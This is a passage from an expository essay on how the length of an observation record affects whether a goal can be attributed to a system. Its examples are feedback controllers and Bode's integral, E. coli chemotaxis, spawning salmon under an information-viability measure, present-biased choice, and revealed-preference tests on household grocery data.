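The physical reason for the trade-off is again delay. A feedback controller acts only after a disturbance has changed the measured temperature, and its correction takes time to reach the room. When the loop gain falls off with frequency as fast as Bode's condition requires, corrections at high frequencies lag by enough of a cycle to add to the disturbance. A stronger controller makes larger corrections at every frequency, including those where they add to the disturbance.

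Stein compares the integral to a conservation law and proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt". A control designer is then like a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never get rid of it. Nearly all the dirt has to fit inside the usable range of frequencies, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Although frequencies go on to infinity, spreading the dirt too thinly to notice would require the loop to follow a precise design over an enormous range of them. Real hardware stops behaving predictably well before that, because motors have limited power, structures bend and computers sample at finite rates.

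The constraint affected the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic help. Unstable systems are harder to control because their integral is positive, so amplification outweighs reduction. Bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians a second. The designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians a second, which corresponds to a period of about 2 seconds. Stein calculated that any controller that achieved this must amplify faster disturbances by about 75 per cent. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the usual stability requirements.

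The theorem doesn't apply to every regulator. Suppose the heating power in our room is proportional to the error, with nine units of heat for each degree, and the heat reaches the room without delay. Then L = 9/(s+1) has only one pole, and S never exceeds 1. The controller reduces slow disturbances to a tenth of their size, barely affects very fast ones, and amplifies none. But if the radiator takes a few minutes to warm up, it adds a second pole, and Bode's integral is zero again.

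The on-off thermostat isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, but it does produce a disturbance of its own. In steady weather, constant heating at half power would hold the first room at exactly 20°C, whereas the thermostat makes the temperature rise and fall by a degree every 40 minutes.

### What this means for the regulator's goal

A regulator covered by the theorem resists disturbances only within a band of timescales. The theorem does not fix where the band lies. The designer can move it within the limits of the hardware but cannot extend it to every timescale. In our room, the band starts at a period of 8.9 hours. In theory it has no upper end, because an integral controller resists slower disturbances better. In a real house, it ends where the weather exceeds the heater's power for long enough, someone moves the dial, or the equipment fails.

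The band also affects which records can show regulation. A six-hour record is too short to contain a complete 63-hour swing, and the controller amplifies or leaves alone the swings that do fit. An observer who compared such a record with one from an unregulated room could reasonably conclude that the controller was useless or harmful. A record of several weeks contains both long and short swings, and an observer who separates them by period will find that the controller suppresses the long ones and amplifies some of the short ones.

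The controller can still make the room steadier even though the gains and losses cancel in the integral, so the cancellation doesn't show that it has no goal. The integral gives every frequency equal weight, but outdoor temperature varies more at some frequencies than at others. Suppose it has a daily swing of 10 degrees and a 6.3-hour swing of 1 degree. With constant heating, these produce indoor swings of 9.7 and 0.7 degrees. With the controller, they produce swings of 2.7 and 1.0 degrees. The controller makes the faster swing worse, but the room is much steadier overall.

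Amplification is also not evidence of a second goal at the shorter timescale. When a 6.3-hour disturbance stops, the room returns to the temperature on the dial, as it does after a slow one. The controller is still correcting towards the same target, but too late to help. It passes the test of persistence for disturbances within its band, so a claim about its goal needs to include the timescale of the disturbances as well as the target.

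Stein's example of balancing a broomstick shows that a value of S above 1 may be weak evidence about whether a process has a goal. Someone who balances a stick on one hand can respond to movements up to about 2 cycles a second. Stein assumes a strategy that keeps the worst amplification over that range as low as possible. S is then about 2.2 throughout the range for a stick a metre long, and about 4 for one of 30 centimetres. By this measure, the person makes things worse at every timescale. Yet the long stick stays upright, and without the person it would fall to the floor in a second or two. For something that falls over on its own, it is better to compare standing with falling, which S doesn't measure.

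## Two organisms: a swimming bacterium and a salmon that dies after spawning

Nobody sets a living thing's target, so an observer has to infer it from the organism's behaviour and from how its parts work. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, is a good first case because biologists have measured most of the times involved. The Pacific salmon is a harder case because it stops eating, spawns and dies, while several accounts of goals in biology start from the idea that an organism's basic goal is to keep itself going.

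### Runs, tumbles and a four-second memory

*E. coli* swims by rotating about six thin, helical filaments. When their motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles almost in place. It then starts a new run in a roughly random direction.

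In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published the paths of single cells, recorded with a microscope that followed each cell automatically. Lecuit's *Chemotaxis 1* reproduces one path in which a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. According to Berg's *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1988), runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds. Both vary widely in length, and short ones are the most common.

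In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, runs that happen to carry the cell up the gradient last longer than they would in a uniform liquid, while runs that carry it down last about as long. The cell has no other way of steering, but this difference makes it drift up the gradient. The drift is an example of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals.

The cell finds the gradient by comparing concentrations over time. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends would not work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so every direction would register as an improvement. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison reaches. They fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and released brief pulses of attractant nearby. After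 a pulse, counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about a second and then less likely for about three seconds. In effect, the cell subtracts the concentration over the earlier three seconds from the concentration over the most recent second. The rise and the dip cancelled out, so a steady concentration produces no response, however high it is.

This memory cannot be much shorter or much longer. Only a limited number of molecules reach the cell each second, so a shorter average would be too noisy. Collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by 90 degrees within 10 seconds, so a much older measurement would relate to a direction the cell is no longer swimming in. However, Segall and colleagues found mutants whose memory reaches back at least 40 seconds, long enough for a normal cell to tumble dozens of times.

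Berg describes a 1974 experiment that separated the mechanism from its usual result. He and Brown put cells in a uniform solution in which an enzyme steadily produced an attractant. Conditions improved regardless of where the cells swam, so their runs became longer in every direction and did not take them toward any particular place.

The experiment also shows that the four-second memory is different from the adaptation time. The memory holds recent concentrations but not whether swimming changed them. A cell whose swimming no longer affected the concentrations it encountered would still lengthen its runs whenever the concentration rose. Changing that rule would probably take mutation and selection over many generations.

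### When the drift overtakes the random spread

A cell in a gradient drifts upwards at an average speed v, so after time t it has climbed a distance vt on average. Its tumbles also spread it at random, as often down as up. The typical random displacement along the gradient is √(2Dt), where the diffusion constant D measures how quickly a group of such cells spreads out. Because a square root grows more slowly than t itself, the random displacement is larger at first and the climb is larger later. They are equal when vt = √(2Dt), which gives

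t = 2D/v²

With round figures of 200 square micrometres a second for D and 2 micrometres a second for v, this comes to 100 seconds. Measured values give a similar result. In *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, Grognot and Taute (2021) tracked thousands of *E. coli* cells swimming at about 30 micrometres a second and found that they drifted up the gradient at 2.7 ± 0.3 micrometres a second. A review, *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, gives the measured diffusion constant as 480 to 520 square micrometres a second. If D is 500 and v is 2.7, t is 137 seconds. The uncertainty in the drift alone gives a range of 111 to 174 seconds.

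D and the drift speed have to be measured in cells that swim at similar speeds, because D grows with the square of the swimming speed. D is around 500 for cells swimming at about 30 micrometres a second, and 200 for cells swimming at 20. In a simulation that Berg reports, cells swam at 20 micrometres a second and drifted at 1.7, which with a D of 200 gives 138 seconds. Using a D of 500 with the same drift speed would give nearly six minutes, but that would combine measurements from fast and slow cells.

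The table uses the measured values and assumes that the gradient continues for as long as the cell climbs.

| Length of record | Average climb | Typical random displacement | Cells that end higher than they started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.027 mm | 0.10 mm | 61 in 100 |
| 137 seconds | 0.37 mm | 0.37 mm | 84 in 100 |
| 10 minutes | 1.6 mm | 0.77 mm | 98 in 100 |
| 3 hours | 29 mm | 3.3 mm | Practically all |

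In a ten-second record, 39% of cells finish lower in the gradient than they started, and a typical path is indistinguishable from aimless wandering. Progress is also uneven. In one of Berg's simulated paths, the cell made 35 runs, but two long ones accounted for most of its climb. Someone who watched for ten seconds and missed both would have seen the cell behave as if there were no gradient.

An observer therefore needs to track a single cell for several minutes to see where it is going, but can track each cell for much less time if there are many of them. In one experiment, Grognot and Taute collected 5,045 paths in nine minutes, averaging about seven seconds each. By their formula for statistical error, the uncertainty in a drift estimated from one such path is more than six times the drift itself. With 3,000 paths, the uncertainty falls to about 12 per cent of the drift. This method works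 as long as the cells are alike and the observer knows the direction of the gradient.

The 137 seconds also depends on both the cell and the gradient. In a gradient weak enough to halve the drift, the time would be four times as long, or about nine minutes. In a uniform liquid there would be no drift, so no record would be long enough.

Thornton, Butler and colleagues (2020) simulated swimming cells, including *E. coli*, over a much wider range of times in *Haloarchaea swim slowly for optimal chemotactic efficiency in low nutrient environments*. At first, a cell's displacement grew in proportion to time because the cell was still on its first run. Between about 10 and 100 seconds, displacement grew more slowly, as in a random walk. After that, drift dominated and displacement again grew in proportion to time. A half-second record and an hour-long record can therefore both show a cell moving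 steadily in one direction, while a half-minute record does not. Only the hour-long record is evidence of a target, because a cell does not correct its heading when Brownian motion turns it during a run.

The same paper shows that an organism's life can be too short for the record it would need. It is mainly about salt-loving microbes called archaea, which swim at only about 2 micrometres a second. To follow a spreading chemical, a cell has to outpace the chemical's diffusing molecules. Simulated cells took about two and a half hours to outpace small molecules when swimming at 2 micrometres a second, and more than ten hours at 1 micrometre a second. The real cells divide about every five hours, so at the slower speed only a line of descendants could have a record long enough to show the climb.

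Something similar happens to *E. coli* in the three-hour record. Well-fed cells can divide about every twenty minutes, so three hours may cover nine generations. A gradient is also unlikely to extend for 29 millimetres. If it is 1 millimetre long, a cell reaches the top in about six minutes and then stays nearby, straying and returning. If its drift stayed the same throughout, it would spend about 95 per cent of its time within roughly half a millimetre of the top. That region would be its target set, and a cell moved back to the bottom would return within minutes.

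### A response that climbs first and ends up at the bottom

That estimate assumes that a cell which drifts upwards at first will also end up near the top. In *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State*, Clark and Grant found that it may not. They calculated which kind of memory would make simulated bacteria climb fastest at the start, and which would keep them closest to the peak in the long run. The memory that produced the fastest early climb eventually left the bacteria in the poorest part of the gradient, while the one that gathered them most tightly at the peak sent them downhill at first.

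The cell that climbs fastest at first adds up recent concentrations, giving the latest the most weight, and subtracts nothing. A cell that heads uphill just after a tumble meets rising concentrations and keeps running longer than one that heads downhill, so a group of cells released at one point initially moves up the gradient on average. But when two cells later pass each other at the same spot, the one heading down has just come from higher concentrations. Its total is therefore higher, and it tends to run longer before tumbling than the one heading up. Because this happens all along the gradient, cells build up at the bottom.

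Clark and Grant compare the early movement to gas in a closed tube packed with steel wool, densely at one end and loosely at the other. After each collision, a molecule travels further on average if it heads towards the loose end, so a group released in the middle moves that way at first. But the gas eventually spreads evenly through the free space.

When Clark and Grant optimised for both aims, they obtained a response with a positive part followed by a negative part, much like the one Segall and colleagues had measured. Their model is simple, with movement in one dimension and instantaneous tumbles, and they already knew the curve they hoped to explain. Even so, it gives a plausible reason for the subtraction. Cells in a small pocket of food have time to settle before they divide, but cells in a gradient more than a few millimetres long may not, and a bacterium cannot detect which it is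 in.

The bacterium that only adds is the important case for attributing goals. Its target appears to be the rich end of the gradient over the early part of its record, but the poor end over the whole record. The particle's apparent target in the two-well landscape also changed with the window, but that change required a rare fluctuation. In the bacterium, the same rule produces both movements, and an observer who knew only the first would predict the wrong final position.

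### Viability and the value of information

Grognot and Taute's cells swam towards a chemical that *E. coli* cannot use as food. The cells had a clear target, but reaching it did nothing to keep them alive. Whether that matters depends on what makes something an organism's own goal.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from self-maintenance, asking what a system's information contributes to the system's continued existence. They do not use goals that scientists assign from outside, arguing that information that helps a system reach such a goal means something to the scientists rather than to the system. They also do not rely on what natural selection favoured in the past, which would explain that a frog snaps at small black spots because its ancestors caught flies that way. That approach does not apply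 to things that never evolved, such as synthetic organisms, and it depends on a system's history rather than on how it works now.

The paper divides the world into a system and its environment, and defines the system's viability as the negative of its Shannon entropy at a chosen time τ after the start. Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how widely probability is spread over possible states, and each doubling of the number of equally likely states adds one bit. High viability therefore means the system is probably in one of a small number of states. Living things need this because very few arrangements of their atoms are alive. By one estimate the paper cites, the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

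On this account, low entropy is necessary for life but not sufficient, because a system can be confined to a few states in which it is dead. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same thing, since, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

To calculate the value of information, they compare two versions of the same system. One starts with its actual information about its surroundings. In the other, they scramble the correlation between system and environment, so that the system's internal state no longer matches its surroundings. The value of the information is the first version's viability at τ minus the second's. In their example, birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If each bird were moved to a random forest, more of them would die within a year, so the information has a high value. Swapping rocks between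 fields would make almost no difference to their viability after a year.

The result depends on τ even in these examples. If Kolchinsky and Wolpert had set τ to an hour for the birds, the value would have been close to that for the rocks, because no bird would have had time to starve. They advise choosing a timescale on which information can affect survival, and for humans they suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. They also suggest that one could choose the τ that maximises the measure.

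Their worked model has five places in a row, with food in one of them and an agent in the middle. The agent moves towards the food location stored in its internal record, and eats if it comes within one place of the food. Its store starts at five units and falls by one at each step if it doesn't eat. It dies when the store reaches zero, which adds 100 bits of entropy. At τ = 5 steps, accurate information is worth about 22.1 bits. At τ = 4, the same information would be worth far less, because an unfed agent dies only on the fifth step.

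The value can also be negative. In a second version, the agent moves away from the recorded location of the food. Its information is just as accurate but now makes starvation more likely, and the value at τ = 5 is about −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this to a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. They call such behaviour pathological and see the theory's ability to assign negative value to information as an advantage.

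### The salmon at one day and at one year

Pacific salmon hatch in fresh water, grow at sea for several years and then return, usually to the stream where they hatched. Around the time they enter the river they stop feeding and live on their own fat and muscle. A female digs nests in the gravel and lays a few thousand eggs, which a male fertilises. Nearly all the adults die within a few weeks.

Over the months of the journey, the salmon's return to spawn passes the usual tests of goal-directedness. If a flood carries a fish downstream, the fish swims back up, which shows persistence. Fish from distant parts of the ocean reach the same stream, which shows plasticity. The difficulty arises only when we ask whether the behaviour also serves the salmon's self-maintenance.

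Scrambling all of a salmon's information would not answer this, because the fish would also lose track of food and predators. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow a partial scramble that removes only some of the distinctions the system can make. Suppose we scramble only the cues for spawning: the season, the smell of the home stream and the position of suitable gravel. The survival figures in the table are invented. To calculate the values, we count the 100 bits of entropy that death adds in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model and ignore smaller changes.

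| Start | τ | What we scramble | Alive with the information | Alive after scrambling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the spawning ground | One day | Everything the fish senses | 98 in 100 | 95 in 100 | +3 bits |
| On the spawning ground | One day | Cues for spawning | 98 in 100 | 98 in 100 | 0 |
| On the spawning ground | One year | Cues for spawning | None | None | 0 |
| At sea, nine months before spawning | One year | Cues for spawning | None | 40 in 100 | −40 bits |

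When τ is a day, the salmon's information has positive value overall because it helps the fish avoid bears and hold its place in the current, but the part that guides spawning has a value near zero. When τ is a year, the value of the spawning information depends on when the year starts. If it starts when the salmon reaches the spawning ground, the value is still near zero, because the fish's decline is already irreversible and it will be dead in a year whether or not it finds the right gravel. If the year starts at sea, the spawning cues may bring on changes that the fish would otherwise have postponed, in which case their value is negative.

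The 40 in 100 assumes that a salmon without the cues would go on feeding instead of maturing. Some evidence suggests that maturing kills it. O. H. Robertson reported in 1961 that kokanee, sockeye salmon that spend their whole lives in fresh water, lived years longer if he castrated them before they matured. But castration doesn't show what would happen without the cues. If an internal clock starts maturation anyway, the value in the last row is zero.

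On these assumptions, no choice of τ gives the spawning cues a clearly positive value. A short τ only ends the measurement before the harm appears. If the value is negative, the salmon is classed with the bacterium that swims away from food, which seems wrong because nothing in the fish has malfunctioned. An account based on natural selection avoids this problem because it can explain spawning by the fact that the salmon's ancestors left descendants that way.

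Spawning is also not self-undermining in the way that the predator's hunting was. The predator destroyed the prey that its hunting depended on, but spawning usually achieves its goal, which was never the salmon's survival.

### Constraints that last for a limited time

Kolchinsky and Wolpert look at a system's condition at one moment, τ. Organisational accounts, a family of theories in the philosophy of biology, describe how an organism rebuilds its parts and require at least two timescales at once.

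Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define a constraint as something that affects a process while remaining unchanged by it, on the timescale of that process. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Suppose each reaction takes a hundredth of a second and the enzyme breaks down after a day. The enzyme stays the same on the timescale of one reaction, and it can assist more than eight million reactions before it breaks down. On the timescale of a week, it is a product that the cell has to keep making. To make new copies, the cell needs other constraints, which also wear out and need replacing.

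Montévil and Mossio say an organism has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their replacement. No single timescale can show this, because a record of a few seconds shows the cell's parts doing work but not how the cell replaces them, while monthly readings would show the replacement but not the work.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build on this idea in *A Matter of Time*, arguing that an organism can only produce itself over time because its constraints act, decay and form again at different rates. They define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the organism's viability, and reserve "agency" for organisms that also adjust how they interact with their environment in anticipation of possible futures. In their view, returning to a preferred state is not enough for goal-directedness, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all do something like it. A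 household thermostat also fails their test because its user supplies its purpose and it cannot make a new relay when the old one wears out.

During one afternoon, a salmon feeding at sea and a salmon on the spawning ground both have a working heart, gills and muscles. Over two months, the salmon at sea keeps renewing its tissues, while the spawning salmon's gut wastes away and it burns its muscle as fuel. Viability at τ of a day is still high for both. An observer who tracks the replacement of parts can see that the spawning salmon's self-maintenance is failing well before the fish dies, but only if the record is long enough for healthy tissue to have renewed itself.

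In *Defining agency*, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. They say that agency extends in both space and time, at different scales. López-Díaz and Gershenson list the paper among accounts that count too many systems as agents because they equate agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. That criticism seems unfair, because the definition also requires a system to define its own individuality, which a thermostat does not do.

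The salmon raises a different problem for the definition, which, taken strictly, counts the fish as an agent when it flees a bear but not when it spawns, although spawning takes more planning and lasts much longer. When the salmon dodges a bear, it regulates its exchanges with the environment and sustains itself as a result, within seconds. It regulates those exchanges at least as skilfully when it chooses a nest site, but the result does not sustain it over any period.

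### Whether offspring extend the system

Defenders of self-maintenance can reply that the salmon's offspring are part of what it maintains. López-Díaz and Gershenson leave room for this, since they count a part as functional if it helps to maintain or reproduce the organisation it belongs to. Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argue in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that parent and offspring belong to a larger self-maintaining system that outlives them both. On this view, the guts that grow in the salmon's young replace the one that wasted away in the parent.

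We can test the reply by repeating the calculation for a fish together with its descendants. Entropy is awkward to use for a system that begins as one fish and becomes thousands of eggs, so we use a simpler measure of viability that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, the probability that the system is in a viable state. We count a line of descent as viable if at least one member is alive.

In a stable stock, each spawning fish has on average two offspring that survive to spawn. If that number varied only by chance, about 86% of spawners would have at least one such offspring, and with a four-year life cycle, about 81% would still have living descendants after twelve years. The real figures are probably lower, because one flood can destroy a whole nest. But a salmon that never spawns leaves no descendants, so by twelve years the value of the spawning cues is clearly positive.

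The reply also explains why, in several species, the female guards her nest until she is too weak to continue. Guarding does not contribute to her self-maintenance, but it keeps other females from digging up her eggs.

So the reply gets the sign right, but only by changing the system during the calculation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the division between system and environment stays the same from time zero to τ, and they leave changing boundaries, such as those of growing systems, to future work. At the start of the salmon's year, the eggs are inside the mother. By the end, the young are swimming on their own and her carcass is part of their environment. Keeping the young in the system and removing the carcass requires a rule that the idea of low entropy does not provide.

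Each young salmon also has two parents, so it belongs to two of these extended systems, and the overlap grows with each generation. If each fish had two surviving offspring and family lines never overlapped, a salmon would have about four grandchildren and, after fourteen generations, more than 16,000 descendants in that generation alone. In a stock of 10,000, the lines must merge long before then. Within a century or so, nearly every surviving line would include almost the whole stock. At that timescale, the system whose maintenance counts is almost the whole stock rather than one salmon's family, and it is the same system for all the founders whose lines survived.

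A defender can accept this and hold that the lineage was always the system that mattered. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that each living thing's basic goal is to maintain itself. It also leads to opposite assessments of Robertson's castrated kokanee, which maintained themselves better than other fish, since they went on living for years, but failed completely as members of a lineage. Extending τ does not settle which assessment is right, because they concern different systems, the individual fish and its lineage.

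*E. coli* reproduces by dividing, so what helps a cell maintain itself usually helps its lineage too. A cell that has swum to water with more nutrients grows faster and splits in two, leaving no dead parent behind. An observer with a three-hour record therefore rarely has to decide whether the swimming served the cell or its lineage.

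## A person whose preferences reverse as a reward comes near

Unlike a bacterium or a salmon, a person can say what they want, but the answer may depend on when someone asks. Suppose a woman chooses $100 this evening over $120 in a week. If she had chosen between the same two payments, on the same dates, a month earlier, she would have picked the $120.

She would make both choices if she gave full weight to a reward she receives now and multiplied every later reward by 0.7, however long the delay. This evening the 120 counts as 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she takes the 100. A month ahead, both rewards are delayed and count as 70 and 84, so she prefers the 120. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias". Gul and Pesendorfer describe experiments in which people likewise preferred the earlier reward when it was immediate and the later one when both were delayed. The numbers here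 stand for enjoyment on the day rather than money, since someone with a credit card could choose the 120 and spend part of it early.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people will carry out a plan they once thought best, if they are free to reconsider it and learn nothing new. The choice between two dates depends on the ratio of their weights. A month ahead, the woman gives both dates a weight of 0.7, so the ratio is 1. On the evening itself, the ratio is 0.7. People will keep to their plan if the ratio stays the same as the dates approach, and Strotz proved that this happens only if each extra week of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. That number is the discount factor, which is also used to train AI policies.

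The table compares the woman with two other people. One has a constant discount factor of 0.8 a week, and the other has hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + 0.25t) for a delay of t weeks. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), reports that psychologists, including George Ainslie, had concluded from research on animals and people that discounting is roughly hyperbolic. Each cell gives the weighted value of the 100, then of the 120 that arrives a week later.

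| Time until the 100 arrives | Every delay weighted 0.7 | Hyperbolic weights | Constant factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 70 and 84 | 50 and 53 | 41 and 39 |
| One week | 70 and 84 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 77 |
| None | 100 and 84 | 100 and 96 | 100 and 96 |

The person with hyperbolic weights changes her mind a week before the 100 arrives. The woman in our example changes hers only when she can have the 100 immediately. The person with the constant factor prefers the 100 throughout.

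### One evening and a year of savings plans

All three take the 100 this evening, so an observer who sees only that choice can't tell them apart. If the observer assumes a constant discount factor, it has to be below 100/120, or about 0.83 a week. Compounded over 52 weeks, that implies she would take 100 today rather than 1.3 million in a year. In fact she would wait a year for anything over 143. The evening's choice is evidence about a goal horizon of one week, but it is very weak evidence about longer ones.

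Suppose that once a month for a year she makes a savings plan, choosing between 100 in four weeks and 120 in five. She picks the 120 every time. An observer who sees only the plans will conclude that she is patient and wants the larger amount. But if she is free to change her mind when the 100 becomes available, she takes it every time and ends up with 1,200 instead of 1,440.

With both the plans and the evenings, the observer has 24 choices, half for each reward. Whether they contradict each other depends on how the observer describes the rewards. If "100 now" and "100 in four weeks" count as different rewards, the same 0.7 rule fits all 24 choices. If the reward is "100 on 1 June", she chose against it in May and for it in June. Strotz draws this distinction with a glass of champagne on his birthday, which he may value for its date or for how soon it comes. The 0.7 rule predicts her choices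 well, but it doesn't identify an outcome for 1 June that she pursues all month.

*"Eyes Open" Self Control*, from Ainslie's website, reports a definition of impulsiveness as a temporary preference for something poorer by a person's usual standards. Which reward she usually prefers depends on what the observer counts. She prefers the 120 for four weeks at a time and the 100 for only a single evening, which seems to make the 120 her usual preference. If the observer counts only the choices that took effect, she usually prefers the 100.

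Better evidence comes from what she will pay to bind herself. A month ahead, the 120 is worth 14 more to her than the 100, so she would give up as much as 14 that day to stop herself changing her mind later. Strotz thought people often paid to bind themselves. His examples include Christmas Clubs, which are savings schemes with low returns that are hard to justify otherwise. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. Laibson points out that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and that over two-thirds of this was in assets that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as homes and pensions. He acknowledges that people also hold such assets for other reasons, so the total is weak evidence of a wish to be bound.

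Someone who foresees the reversal but cannot prevent it may choose the best plan among those she will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. She would then plan on the 100 from the start, and a year's record would show twelve plans and twelve matching choices, as it would for the person with the constant factor. An observer could still distinguish the two by offering to lock in the 120 for a fee, because only she would pay it.

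Paying to have the 100 removed doesn't prove that her preferences change. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a rival model in which preferences stay consistent over time but include a response to temptation. In this model, she may pay because resisting the 100 is unpleasant, and she can want it removed in both May and June.

Strotz doubted that any principle could settle which of her preferences should count, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In practice, he suggested trusting people's choices about dates that are not near, such as how to divide their spending over the rest of their lives, starting a couple of years from now. He reasoned that Mr. Smith is probably as good a judge as anyone of how much Mr. Smith in 1960 matters compared with Mr. Smith in 1970. That would favour the 120. However, it assumes that distance improves her judgement, and someone who thinks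 the evening preference is equally hers has no reason to accept that.

### Testing a record of purchases

Economists can check a record of someone's choices for a stable goal without asking about their plans. According to *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024), the usual standard of rationality in economics is that a person maximises a utility function that stays the same across many observed choices. A utility function assigns higher numbers to options the person likes better. *GARP for Kids* credits Paul Samuelson with showing in 1938 that economists could study rational choice using only observable data.

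The test uses prices. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5. Two apples and one loaf would have cost 4, leaving money to spare. Assuming the shopper always prefers more, the purchase shows a preference for the basket with two loaves. The next month, apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1. The shopper now buys two apples and one loaf for 5, although one apple and two loaves would have cost 4, which shows the opposite preference. No single set of preferences fits both purchases, though many fit either one alone.

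A pair like this violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. The generalised axiom also rules out longer cycles, in which a shopper prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of choices fits one stable set of preferences exactly when it contains no such cycle.

A longer record can't remove a contradiction, because the two conflicting purchases are still in it. It can add new ones, since each new purchase might conflict with any earlier one. Two purchases make one pair to compare, 13 make 78 and 26 make 325. A shopper who has passed the test so far may fail it next month, and after that can never pass again. A longer record made the swimming bacterium's direction clearer because its wrong turns averaged out, but this test is all-or-nothing, so later consistent purchases can't offset a contradiction.

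*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how serious a violation is by the profit a hypothetical trader could make from it, as a share of the shopper's spending. The trader buys each of the shopper's baskets in the month when it costs 4 and sells it to the shopper in the month when it costs 5. The trader makes 2 and the shopper spends 10, so the money pump index is 20 per cent. Unlike the number of contradictions, the index for a typical violation need not rise as the record gets longer.

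### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. The data cover 104 weeks and 103,345 transactions in fourteen categories, such as cereal, coffee and ice cream. They combined the purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly because people stock up. A household that buys a month's coffee in one week and none in the next three could appear to change its tastes from week to week. Grouping purchases into longer periods can therefore remove apparent contradictions, which extending the record cannot do.

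Of the 494 households, 395 contradicted themselves in at least one pair of periods. Looking for cycles of three or four periods added one more household, although it raised the number of possible cycles from 325 to 95,225. Among these households, the median number of contradictory pairs was two out of 325, and the mean was three. If three such pairs fall evenly across the two years, a one-year record contains fewer than one of them on average. Many of these households would therefore probably have shown no contradiction in a one-year record.

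The contradictions were small, with an index of about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the price data could account for them. They knew the shelf prices but not all the coupons, so they used the variation in coupon discounts to estimate the size of the errors. With errors of that size, they could not reject rational choice for any violation. Even with errors one-fifth as large, they could reject it for only about 5 per cent of violations, though the test rejects too rarely by design.

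They also argue that the small index suggests stable tastes, since a household that switched between two sets of preferences would contradict itself even after small price changes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the trader's profit on a pair of purchases is the change in prices multiplied by the change in quantities. A large change in taste therefore costs the household little if prices have hardly moved. The same problem affects their check on ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. If tastes change with the seasons, contradictions between summer and winter should be larger than others, but the index was 1.52 per cent for those pairs and 2.16 per cent for winter and spring. The researchers point out that groceries tend to be cheaper when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change in taste.

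Passing the test may not be good evidence of stable preferences either, because a purely random shopper can pass it. In a simulation where households divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the generalised axiom, compared with 396 of the real households. This is probably because spending spread randomly over many brands produces fairly similar baskets every month, while real households buy a few brands and switch between them.

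A household can also include people with different tastes, such as parents and children. Larger households did better than smaller ones, however, which suggests that these differences were not the main source of the contradictions. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* avoids the problem by using ten years of grocery purchases from 1,193 people who lived alone. Dividing the ten years into four-week periods would give 8,385 pairs of periods per person, so some contradictions are almost inevitable.

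Neither set of data is well suited to finding present bias, because shoppers make nearly all these choices at the shelf, when the reward is close. If someone resolves every Sunday to stop buying ice cream but buys it every Friday, their receipts show a consistent pattern. More years of receipts would not reveal the conflict, because they would not include choices made at different lengths of time before the reward.

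### The person at a moment and the person over time

The test assumes that the same agent bought both the loaves and the apples. If two different people had bought them, nobody would call the purchases contradictory. Some philosophers think that whether the agent is the same matters less than it seems to.

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* compares a physicist called Fickle Frank with the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt. Frank changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. The physicists at the conference hold at least a dozen different interpretations among them, but only Frank seems irrational. This suggests that rationality requires people to agree with their earlier selves but not with each other. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If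 the physicists all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

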